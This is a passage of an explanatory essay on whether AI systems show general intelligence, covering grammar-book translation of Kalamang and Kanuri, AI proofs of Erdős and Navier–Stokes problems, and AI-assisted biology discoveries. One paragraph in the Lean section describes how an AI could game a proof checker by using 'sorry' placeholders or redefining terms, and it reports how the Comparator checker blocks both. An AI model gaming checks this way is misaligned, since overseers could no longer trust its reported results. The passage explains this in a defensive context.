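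Later scores will be harder to interpret because the examples, the human translations and the rules are all public. A model trained on the rules is in much the same position as one given them in the prompt, so a future score of 90% could be due to better translation or to contamination. Zouhar and colleagues plan to keep releasing new examples, and a model's score on examples written after its training would be much better evidence of how well it translates.

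## Languages with little written text

German, Chinese and Japanese have billions of words of text online, while most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little. People can learn a language without reading billions of words, so a system that needs that much text to translate well may lack an ability that people have. Learning from less text would also be useful. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages that have a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages, far more than have enough text to train a translation system in the usual way.

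### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has very few speakers and almost no presence on the web, but a 500-page grammar of it was published in 2022. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave LLMs that grammar and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the models could also use a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The test had 50 short sentences in each direction. A linguist did the same task after studying the same material.

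Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is *fish* and the system writes *fishes*. The output contains all three two-letter sequences in the reference (fi, is, sh), so recall is 3/3, but only three of its five sequences are in the reference, so precision is 3/5. Because chrF weights recall more heavily than precision, the score for two-letter sequences is 88. The full measure uses sequences of up to six characters. Synonyms earn little credit, and a score of 57 doesn't mean that 57% of the sentences are right.

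In translation into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 and the linguist scored 57.0. The 2023 models couldn't process the whole grammar book at once, so Tanzer and colleagues had to select parts of it. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the entire book in one prompt, scored 59.1.

That result is thin evidence that the model translates better than a human learner. The model led by only 2.1 points on 50 sentences, and Shaw and colleagues, who repeated the test with GPT-4.1, put the standard deviation of such a score at about 3 points. The comparison also depends on one person. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, say this person could have learned some Kalamang from the test sentences themselves. In Google's follow-up, the human learner, who wasn't fluent, rated both the model's translations and their own.

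### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book teaches through explanations and translated sentences. In one Kalamang sentence from the book, *bal* means "dog", *sor* "fish" and *na* "eat". *Sor* comes before the verb and has the ending *=at*, which marks the fish as the thing eaten. A reader could learn this from an explanation of how Kalamang treats objects or work it out from several translated sentences.

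Aycock and colleagues tested which of these the models were using. They sorted the book by hand into translated examples and explanatory prose, then gave different combinations to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the Pro model. They merged the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100 and scored the results with chrF++, which also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words, roughly | Into Kalamang | Into English |
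|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but they helped much less than the examples. Adding them to the examples made no real difference to translation into English and raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute even that gain to vocabulary, because the explanations mention Kalamang words that the examples lack. Across their prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the material predicted the score well. For translation into Kalamang, a prompt with five well-chosen examples per word scored higher than the whole book, though it was less than 1% as long.

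This is strong evidence that examples matter more than explanations, but weaker evidence that explanations are useless. The score measures shared characters, so it depends mostly on choosing the right words, and a correct *=at* adds very little. The examples also contained some grammar, because linguists add a gloss to each one that labels every part of the sentence (*sor=at* becomes "fish, object"). When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini a tidied list of the examples, adding the glosses raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but didn't improve translation into English. Some of that gain probably comes from seeing which word means what, but some may come from the grammatical labels.

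They also trained a small translation model, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's 200-language system No Language Left Behind, on the book's example sentences for an hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. A system therefore doesn't need general intelligence to translate into Kalamang at this level.

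Most later work supports Aycock and colleagues. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) notes that Tanzer and colleagues' own checks had already pointed to the sentence pairs. Shaw and colleagues cite a test on 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo did better without the full grammar in all but three cases. The main exception comes from invented languages, which no model can have met before. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that LLMs could learn such languages from grammatical descriptions to some extent, but struggled with the more complex rules.

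### Training models to use a description

Models may use grammars badly because they have had little practice using them. Šnajdr and colleagues tested this on two small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, dictionary entries for its words, a few translated examples and, where available, two passages from a grammar. They trained one version of each model by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference translation. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons before translating and receives the translation's chrF score as its reward.

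The larger model's results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Five languages not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best on the languages the model had practiced and made it worse on the others. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on both groups, and raised the score for translating into Kalamang, one of the five languages, from 0.26 to 0.35. So it seems developers can train a model, at least a little, to look things up and apply them in a new language.

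The gain is from a low base, and no speakers of these languages judged the translations. "Unseen" means only that Šnajdr and colleagues left the languages out of their own training. One of the five is Guarani, which Aycock and colleagues treat as a language already in LLMs' training data. The prompts combined a dictionary, examples and grammar, so the comparison doesn't show that the models had learned to use the grammar.

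### A linguist and a model try Kanuri

Shaw and colleagues made the best comparison so far between a model and a person. They used Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria and its neighbors, but very little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar that had not been digitized before, so GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have read it in training. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 English sentences using the grammar and a dictionary. He labeled the grammatical parts of each sentence, looked up the words, found the relevant sections of the grammar, and then added the endings and corrected the word order.

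Native speakers translated the same sentences. Kanuri speakers then chose the more natural of two versions of each sentence without seeing the English. To check the meaning, they translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. A translator as good as the native speakers would win half of these comparisons.

| Translator and material | chrF | Wins for meaning | Wins for naturalness |
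|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and whole grammar | 17.7 | 11% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and examples | 19.2 | 14% | 8% |
| Linguist, dictionary and whole grammar | 19.3 | 13% | 6% |

(Shaw and colleagues report the wins doubled, so that 100% means no difference from a native speaker.)

GPT-4.1 and the linguist did about equally badly. One English sentence was advice to keep away from anyone shouting in public. Translated back into English, the model's Kanuri version read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." The native speaker's version kept its meaning when translated back.

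Shaw and colleagues had expected the grammar to be most useful for health and aid texts, which its examples hardly cover, but it wasn't. GPT-4.1 scored 23.4 with the whole grammar and 24.3 with just the examples, and did equally well on meaning with either.

The scores also suggest that the Kalamang test was too easy. GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 on Kalamang with the grammar and examples, but no more than 24.3 on these Kanuri texts. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but within Kanuri the model did much better on simple sentences from a language course (32.6) than on the longer, more natural ones (19.2). A model can most easily assemble a translation from a grammar book's examples when the sentence is short and similar to those in the book.

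### Small languages at WMT26

Most small languages have at least some text, so a system can combine what it learned in training with whatever a user supplies. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced in March that the competition would include translation from English into three such languages: Ligurian and Ladin, both from northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Scandinavia. WMT26 (2026) lists a Ligurian heritage council and a Ladin cultural institute among the partners that sponsored the test translations and human evaluation.

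Human scores for these three languages don't seem to be public yet. The scores should help settle the argument about grammars, because the programme published by Machine Translate lists an LLM agent called Grammatist that uses explicit linguistic knowledge. It also lists a system for Northern Sámi built from dictionaries and translated rules, an approach much older than LLMs.

The evidence on these languages so far comes mainly from automatic scores. A study in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) tested how well several small LLMs translate between Italian and six regional languages, including Ligurian. The models performed poorly in both directions, and further training did not improve the one model on which it was tried, though larger models may well do better.

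Garland and Berger (2026) found in *Pterodactyl* that automatic judges of Northern Sámi are hard to build. They entered WMT26's separate contest for such judges, though neither of them speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages from the competition's training data, assumed that 1,000 were free of errors, and damaged the rest by deleting text, changing punctuation and inserting random words. They admit that this was nowhere near a real test set. A judge that can spot a random word might still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, an error LLMs are more likely to make.

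### How many languages have human evidence?

The broadest system is Meta's Omnilingual MT. It supports more than 1,600 languages, according to Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) in *Omnilingual MT*, but the quality varies widely. By their measure, it understands just over 400 languages sufficiently well, about twice as many as earlier models. It translates at better than a trivial level from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200.

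Translating out of a small language is easier than translating into it. A model that recognizes a few words can fill in the rest with fluent English, but to write the small language, it has to produce the right words and endings itself. An English speaker can similarly guess the meaning of a Dutch headline without being able to write one. When Alastruey and colleagues tested translation from English with Bible texts in 1,560 languages, many general models produced text that didn't remotely resemble the target language. The team's specialized models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a general LLM with 70 billion.

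Evidence from human judges covers far fewer languages. Alastruey and colleagues describe their collection of human ratings as the largest of its kind by language coverage, and it covers 161 translation directions (English into Kanuri and Kanuri into English would count as two). These could include at most 322 languages, less than 5% of the world's total. Many directions share a large language such as English, so the true number is probably below 160, or about 2%. Smaller studies like the one on Kanuri add a few more. A reasonable guess is that human judges have assessed machine translation for between 100 and 200 languages, and they may well have found it poor for many of them.

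### Is learning from a book a fair demand?

Very few people could translate into Kalamang after reading a reference grammar, so failing to do it doesn't put a system below the average adult. Aycock and colleagues point out that linguists write these books to describe a language, not to teach it. Their objection might apply to people too. Shaw and colleagues never gave their linguist the example sentences without the explanations, so we don't know whether the explanations helped him.

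The models have roughly matched a person given the same material, although the comparisons involve one human learner per language. The models had already been trained on text in hundreds of languages and could process an entire grammar at once. On the other hand, none of these experiments used a leading model of 2026.

The demand is fairer if it is about learning a language by any means. Somebody had to learn Kalamang from its speakers before anyone could write a book about it, and people with no training in linguistics pick up new languages by listening, trying out sentences and getting corrected. In a comparable test, a system would question speakers for several weeks and then translate without its transcripts. GPT-5, which scored zero for storing new memories, would probably have failed this test even if it had understood every correction at the time.

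## Solving open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good field for testing whether an AI system has discovered anything, because readers need to trust the author less than in any other part of science. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. Mathematicians can therefore settle whether a proof is correct much more decisively than professional translators, who often disagree, can judge the quality of a translation.

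### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for each other and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, so a program can check it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. The sum of two even numbers, 2j and 2k, is also even because 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). To prove this in Lean, the author must define "even" and justify every step, including the one from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contains the rule for that step, so the author can cite it. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that each step follows from earlier theorems or from Lean's axioms, its basic assumptions.

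An AI system might submit a Lean proof that doesn't establish the intended claim. It could fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which assumes the missing part. It could also redefine "even" so that every number counts as even, which would make any claim that a number is even trivially true. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a checker called Comparator that blocks both tricks. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement and definitions are identical to a trusted copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It also rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

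Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question that people wanted to answer. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so a careless statement about differences might have an easy proof that has nothing to do with the real problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent that settled nine formal statements drawn from seven problems, but clearly settled only four of the problems themselves. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim for one kind and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third. OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August, and SiliconANGLE (2026) made the similar point that mathematicians still have to confirm that each statement is the right one and judge whether the result matters.

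### Problems that somebody has already solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers the research organization Epoch AI already has. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not exactly the same six. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

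OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, which raises a concern about contamination. But a score of 97.6% means Astra failed only about one problem, so it must also have solved nearly all the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

The First Proof project used problems closer to real research. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own work, whose solutions they had never published. In the second round, expert referees reviewed 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

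An open problem is an even better test of discovery because there should be no solution to memorize. However, people can be wrong about which problems are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't know of those papers.

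### Sixty-eight open problems and a fixed budget

Bloom later worked with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI on a more careful test. They wanted to address a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

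Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet connection or human guidance, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem that Astra solved.

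Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which together cost over $220,000.

| Erdős problem | What Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers whose sums are all different can be smaller than Erdős expected | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network that is always close enough to being two-colorable needs at most three colors | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
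| 126 | Adding n different numbers in pairs gives sums with at least roughly √n different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree (a branching shape without loops) of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For any fraction α from 1 up to 2, avoiding some pattern limits a network of n points to roughly n^α links | 1 of 3 | $617 |

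Astra was very reliable on two of these problems and much less so on the other three. Problem 1 doesn't count toward the official score of two because its cheapest solution cost more than $300. Astra never solved the remaining 63 conjectures, although the researchers completed 172 attempts at 56 of them. These failures may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still exhaust its budget before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

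The problems on the list soon looked easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them, reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

### Coins that reveal themselves

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931, when he was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

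Suppose you want to mint a set of coins, one of each value, so that you can always tell from the total which coins somebody paid with. Coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 work. A total of 11, for example, can only be 8 + 2 + 1. Coins worth 1, 2 and 3 don't work, because a total of 3 could be the 3 coin or 1 + 2. The problem is to find how small the most valuable coin can be for a given number of coins.

If each coin is worth twice the one before, starting from 1, the largest of n coins is worth half of 2ⁿ. With four coins that is 8, but coins worth 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give a different total for every selection, and the largest is worth only 7. Each coin is either in the payment or not, so n coins allow 2ⁿ selections, each of which must have a different total. With four coins, the 16 totals must all fit between 0 and four times the largest coin, so that coin must be worth at least 4.

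Erdős conjectured a much stricter limit for large sets, that the largest coin must always be worth at least some fixed, perhaps tiny, fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets then known, the largest coin was worth about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, even one billionth, there is a set of coins whose largest is worth less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

The proof gets the coins from a sequence of larger and larger matrices (grids of numbers), but it doesn't show how many coins you need to get below a given fraction. Bloom thinks a little more work could probably fix this. While trying to understand the argument, he rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular arrangements of points in space), which he found more natural.

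This is clearly a real discovery, but its originality is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to existing methods can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea. They call Astra's proof for problem 548 "surprisingly short and elegant", and expect the proof for problem 571 to take some time to understand.

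### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters use them routinely, but mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow obeying them could break down. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had shown that a fluid's speed can grow without limit within a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape as it speeds up. The energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe one at that point.

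The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B say that the fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D say that the motion can break down under a suitable smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which would be enough to settle the prize problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it, but would leave open whether the motion can break down without an outside force. The company has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

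Astra wrote a Lean version of the proof in 17 hours. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct, but they had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

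The agents produced the argument, but people contributed more here than in the Erdős test. OpenAI's staff picked the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different versions of it to different groups of agents, along with some easier problems, including a similar one about fluids without viscosity. When about 100 agents solved that one, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

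Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies seeing any of their work before they published it, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly. The dispute is mainly about credit, but a proof that relied on somebody's unpublished ideas would also be weaker evidence that the system can think originally.

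### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Some fully solve open problems and others make partial progress. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family counts as one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems.

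The most famous claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The zeta function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region that kept narrowing higher up the complex plane. The new manuscript claims to exclude them wherever the real part is greater than 7/8. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying this would win a human "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honor in mathematics. It would still not prove the hypothesis, and the release didn't solve any Millennium problem.

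Only part of the collection has Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 (34%) had one when OpenAI released them. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results. A Lean proof largely rules out a mistake in the argument, so the remaining risk is that the formal statement is wrong. Without a Lean proof, readers have to check the argument as well.

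OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs and clarifying statements and assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

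Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because nobody could have read most of the papers carefully in that time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, which seems reasonable. The solutions on Epoch AI's list have the best independent support, since Bloom had chosen those problems before the release and the page links to OpenAI's Lean proofs and papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group hadn't endorsed them.

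Many of the papers are also hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague found one so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the main results, and its output described the proof as a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence against the result, because a less capable model may have failed to follow the proof. Reactions to the release as a whole ranged from Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said it began a new era, to the Association for Human Mathematics, which rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject and called on mathematicians to stop working with the company.

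### Do new theorems show general intelligence?

Very few people ever prove a theorem that experts have wanted for decades. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year. A few of the systems' results may already belong in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier, reserved for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The theorems also count against the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", even if the models mostly combined published techniques in new ways, as human mathematicians often do.

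One objection to the Erdős test is that it leaves out the first step of research, finding a question worth asking, because Bloom had already picked out the important questions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should say is often much harder than proving them. But the model still has to find its own intermediate results on the way to a proof, and doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor without anyone doubting their intelligence.

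It is also unclear how many of the October problems people chose. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself, which would be more impressive than solving them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. The company says that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, but it hasn't published the prompts. Sutherland considers such claims unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

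A more serious objection is that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A system can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures because a checker can quickly show whether a proof works. Developers can use the same kind of feedback in training. There is no such checker for a translated novel, a legal argument or advice to a grieving friend, and a laboratory experiment can take weeks. AI systems could therefore be far more successful in mathematics than in other areas, as in GPT-5's uneven profile.

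Astra, which solved the Erdős problems, also writes software, plays unfamiliar puzzle games and operates a computer. Its theorems are therefore better evidence of general intelligence than the victories of a narrow system like the chess computer Deep Blue. But the most impressive results, the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts, came from internal OpenAI models, not Astra. Until the company releases those models, outsiders can't test whether they are equally good at anything else.

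## Discoveries in the laboratory

A program can check a formal proof, but a claim about how a virus works may take months of experiments to test. It can also be hard to tell whose idea a discovery was, because an AI system may have read the work of people who were close to making it. Both problems came up after Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

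### Repeats next to an enzyme

A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that reads RNA and makes DNA with the matching sequence. Some bacteria use these enzymes to detect viruses, and laboratories use them to copy RNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Anthropic's new biology group had Claude look for unusual reverse transcriptases among 1.9 billion clusters of protein sequences.

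The scientists asked for "interesting new examples" and supplied five known ones. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, they also told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes, which lie next to the enzyme's gene and may work with it. The instructions didn't mention repeated DNA. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, with no human intervention. Goel (2026) writes in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20.

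During the search, one agent sent another to inspect the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed a short repeating sequence. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature and wrote a report for people to read.

The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind modern gene editing. Bacteria with CRISPR copy a row of repeats and the stretches between them into short RNAs, which guide a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Anthropic named the newly found system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats.

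Follow-up work led by people showed that the row also produces a set of separate short RNAs. In earlier published measurements of one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the row probably does something useful for the phage. But the gaps in the row are at least four times as long as CRISPR's, there are no genes for CRISPR's cutting enzymes nearby, and Anthropic hasn't shown that the ART enzyme is active. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", but so far that is a guess.

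According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper on a phage called MarsHill had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude seems to have been the first to recognize the repeats and link them to the enzyme and the partner gene.

### How much did people direct the search?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". That seems a fair description of the computer search, but it doesn't describe the whole project, because people chose the enzyme family, prepared the samples, ran the experiments and made the final interpretation.

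Those people were also experts. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that Yoon used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Choosing reverse transcriptases and their neighboring genes was a good bet that a beginner probably would not have made. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks Claude still had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data. Both can be right, because Claude can deserve credit for noticing the repeats even though experts told it where to look.

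It is less clear how general a system has to be to notice these repeats. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar rows of repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which they had found with a model trained only on DNA. A narrow system can apparently spot the pattern, though Claude also wrote its own search software and checked the literature.

### The claim from Copenhagen

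Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he first saw these enzymes in 2022. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, he told Zimmer that his group had connected them with the RNAs and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published any of this. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that the group had analyzed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself.

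Mestre had used Claude for about three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. The last point is compatible with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished.

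He later told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken anything, and that he thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had shaped the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In an interview published on 16 October in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he still said that these were the same genes in the same viruses. He added that Claude had been able to read his group's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, and that experts had prepared the data for Anthropic's search with Claude. Neither side appears to have published anything since then that would settle the matter.

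Mestre's second explanation seems more likely to me as well. Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a long enough stretch. A model that detects the repeats this reliably from the prompt doesn't need Mestre's notes to find them. Yoon and colleagues also report that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA in general. However, these checks came from Anthropic, and they concern noticing the repeats, not the decision to rank this group of enzymes among the top 20.

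### Two hypotheses from 2025

A similar argument arose in February 2025 over Google's AI co-scientist, a group of LLM agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like shells. A shell needs a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA, but these pieces of DNA make only the shell. The puzzle was how identical pieces had reached different species, since a phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria.

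The Imperial team had found the answer but not yet published it. The elements leave the cell as tailless shells and pick up tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species they can enter. The team gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was a version of this answer. Penadés was surprised and asked Google whether it had access to his computer. Google said it didn't.

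However, New Scientist pointed out that a 2023 paper from Penadés's team had shown that these elements steal phage tails, and that the co-scientist had received this paper. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés agreed that the findings were already in print, but said that the system had combined them. Headlines compared the co-scientist's two days with his laboratory's years of work, which is misleading because the laboratory spent much of that time on experiments. Those experiments are also the best part of the evidence, because they confirmed the hypothesis and the team had done them before the co-scientist proposed it. *Cell* published the work later in 2025.

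FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, went further in May 2025 by having its system, Robin, work through several rounds of experiments. The staff asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away more debris. The staff tested a first ten drugs on retinal cells in the laboratory, and Robin analyzed the results. A drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK worked well, so Robin suggested an experiment to find out why and then proposed more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

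The project took about two and a half months. FutureHouse says that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses, while people did the laboratory work. Robin's role was much larger than the co-scientist's, but the experiments showed only that a drug improved the behavior of cells in a dish, and many drugs that do so later fail in patients. Other researchers had linked ROCK to macular degeneration by 2015, so Robin's main contribution was to propose this particular drug for the dry form of the disease.

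### Vaults in bacteria

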